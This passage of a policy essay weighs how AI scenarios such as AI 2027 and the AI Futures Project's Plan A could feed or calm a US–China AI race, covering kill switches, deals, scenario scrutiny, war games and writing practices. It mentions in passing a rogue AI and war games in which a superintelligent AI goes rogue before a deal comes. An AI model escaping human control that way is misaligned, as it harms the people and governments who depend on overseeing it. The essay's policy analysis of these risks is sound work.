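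The kill switches could also give a country a way to gain an advantage. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes how China, if its economy relied less on AI chips than America's, could sign the deal, wait, and then destroy both countries' data centres to come out ahead. Radar can show that a rival has launched missiles, but nothing comparable shows that an AI is about to become dangerous, so a government might use the switches for some unrelated reason. Friedman similarly worries that such exposed assets would tempt each side to act first in a false alarm.

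The same review points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, only shouting and the threat of destruction. One of the team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design, but that open research and the switches would still improve on the present situation. That may be true of AI accidents, but it is less clear for the danger of war, because a deal that lets each country cripple the other's economy would give them something new to fight about.

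### Whether officials would read it

A reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that politicians would be persuaded by something so strange. Alexander says the team feared that a discussion of how to divide up the galaxies would put off Washington policymakers, so they moved it out of the main text. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

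Vance read *AI 2027*, so a long scenario can reach a senior official, but he was still worried about a Chinese lead afterwards. Zvi expects most people to know Plan A only as a few sentences about slowing AI down, making a deal with China, monitoring the world's computing power and being able to destroy it. Even that summary includes the deal, whereas someone who knows *AI 2027* only in outline may remember little more than a race, a theft and a rogue AI.

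### The race that remains in Plan A

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who gave the team criticism while it was writing the plan, makes the objection closest to the charge against race scenarios. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo thinks the team is inadvertently reinforcing a harmful story about a race with China, and would rather reject the premise of a race because a country that loses control of its AI has not won.

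In Plan A, Washington does very little about AI until Beijing agrees to act too. A reader could conclude that American rules have to wait for China, as Vance suggested when Douthat asked him about a pause. Kokotajlo answered that policymakers already think in terms of a race, and the team wanted to start from there and show them a way out. Zvi agrees, and expects officials would dismiss a story that ignored how little the two countries trust each other.

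But Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that Ngo might be right. He told 80,000 Hours that he sympathised with the criticism that the framing "concedes too much", and that he would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. For example, the government could make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which he thinks now take about half. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25–50%. He argues that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones.

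This revision answers the charge better than the disclaimers do, because its first step doesn't require Washington to trust Beijing. It would also help show which game the two countries are in. Its weak point is the claim about copying. If Chinese companies could keep advancing without American ideas to follow, the gap would close and advocates of racing would blame the rules.

### Five futures instead of one

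In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which sets out five scenarios side by side. In Plateau, AI runs into technical limits, American investment stalls, and Europe builds smaller, cheaper models suited to local languages. The story then branches into one version about whether slower, decentralised AI could make societies more resilient and another called "Decentralised Mayhem".

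In Plateau, no country can win a race to superintelligence because nobody is able to build it. Readers who take that future seriously alongside the others will be less certain that superintelligence is possible. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this uncertainty makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. A set of scenarios can therefore reduce the pressure to race without including any claim about China.

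The drawback is that officials who would rather do nothing can choose the least alarming future. If superintelligence is close, this weakens a true warning more than any other practice considered here. Plateau also now looks less plausible. It has models still struggling with basic reasoning tasks in 2026, but in August of that year Lawfare's host remarked that AI was solving the hardest mathematical problems one after another. Giving odds for each future, and revising them, would make it harder for officials to use the least alarming one to justify inaction.

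Ngo suggested a different way to reduce false certainty: taking the dates out of Plan A so that people would not fixate on 2040. Dates can also affect the race, since expecting AGI early can push countries towards racing. Zvi replied to Ngo that no one can tell such a story properly without dates, and that critics would have mocked Plan A for leaving them out.

The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, whom Zvi also quotes, proposes that people who disagree about AI agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and that sceptics become more open to a slowdown if enough of the signs appear. A scenario built around such signs could warn readers without committing to a particular year. Zvi doubts that people would keep the agreement, because people in AI have already rushed past several things they once called red lines.

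### Testing policies with stories

The AI Futures Project tests policies with a method it calls scenario scrutiny. This means writing out, year by year, what would happen if a government adopted a policy, including how everyone else would respond, to see whether the policy would still work. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI fail this test. He also wants people who plan to muddle through to write out the future they expect.

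He would then add war games, in which somebody's job is to try to defeat the plan. His example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one Japanese rehearsal, the player representing the Americans placed a fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know, and won the real battle in much the same way.

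Scenario scrutiny could be most useful when applied to the advice that critics fear. A month-by-month scenario of Aschenbrenner's plan would have to show how Beijing responds as it sees the American lead grow, and what Washington does when it is time to slow down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly do this when they predict sabotage.

The method can also make a bad policy look good. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that anyone can design a scenario to favour a particular outcome, and that detail creates a false sense of coherence. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team accepts that events will never follow the plan exactly but still sees value in planning. Krier's objection applies to the American victory in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. A player representing Beijing and trying to win might have produced a different ending.

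### Writing practices, tested against the charge

These proposals and criticisms suggest several practices for anyone writing about a US–China AI race. The two marked as inferences in the table follow from the game theory rather than from a particular writer.

| Practice | Who proposes or follows it |
|---|---|
| Label forecast and recommendation | AI Futures Project; Ngo wants the two easier to tell apart within the story |
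| Publish odds | AI Futures Project |
| Estimate whether the rival would hold back if one's own country did | Inference from the assurance game |
| Write the rival as an actor with its own fears | AI Futures Project, in Plan A |
| Check claims about the rival with people who know it | Zvi, who asks for more Chinese perspectives |
| Show where a deal was possible | AI Futures Project; Friedman, for smaller deals |
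| Begin with what one country can do alone | Ngo, and Kokotajlo after the criticism |
| Write jointly across countries | Inference from the need for shared knowledge |

Labels do not weaken a warning, but they do little to reduce distrust because many people never see them. Ngo also found it hard to tell which events Plan A's writers want and which they included for realism. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the two, but a label beside each event would reach more readers.

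Publishing odds helps with Saffron Huang's complaint that forecasts by impressive people make the future seem settled. A reader who learns that Kokotajlo puts a full-speed race at 20% can see that he doesn't regard it as inevitable. But an 18% chance of a deal could sound like evidence that China would refuse one. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. Officials in an assurance game need to know how likely Beijing is to hold back if Washington does, and a scenario could give that probability separately. If the honest estimate were low, publishing it would increase distrust, but it wouldn't spread a false belief in Merton's sense.

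Portraying a rival as frightened can calm readers, as Reagan's belief that the Soviets feared an attack seems to have calmed him. This doesn't have to weaken a scenario's warning, because a frightened country can be dangerous. But writers risk giving the rival the fears they themselves would have in its place. Friedman thinks Plan A does this when it predicts that Chinese leaders will change their position once they understand what is at stake. They might fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI that the Party controls.

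The best protection against that mistake is to consult China specialists. This also addresses the charge most directly, since the belief that critics call false is about China. A true warning would survive the check, because specialists who saw signs of a crash programme would say so. The Centre for Future Generations consulted an independent panel for its scenarios, but it chose the members for their expertise in advanced AI rather than China. China specialists also disagree, as Chan and Pottinger do about what China's progress means, and a scenario could print their disagreement beside the plot.

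Scenarios that show where a deal was possible should raise trust, but they could make readers complacent if the deal always comes in time. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games, and in quite a few of them the United States and China agreed to unplug their data centres. They usually did so too late, often after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. A scenario that shows both the deal and the date after which it would no longer work still warns readers.

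Friedman would have the two governments start with smaller steps, such as notifying each other about large projects, allowing limited visits to civilian data centres, setting up crisis hotlines and keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed in September is close to one of these, so a scenario could start from something that already exists. Small deals would also give each government a record of how the other behaves before either had to risk much.

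A scenario that begins with domestic rules leaves the rival out of its opening chapters, which gives readers less reason to distrust anyone. It still clearly shows the danger of losing control of AI. It might weaken Pottinger's warning about the harm of letting China catch up, so a writer who shares that concern would have to show what happens to the US lead.

Scenarios written jointly by Americans and Chinese would be the hardest to arrange. Restraint requires each government to know what the other believes, and Beijing can learn only what some Americans believe from a scenario written by Americans alone. American and Chinese writers could each decide their own country's moves, as players do in a war game, so that neither side wrote the other as a villain or a convenient partner. The text might become too polite to serve as a warning. Chinese authors might not be free to describe the Party's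 mistakes, and both sides might avoid Taiwan, the most likely place for a war to start. They could publish two versions of any event they disagreed about, so that officials in each capital could at least see where the other side's account differs from their own.
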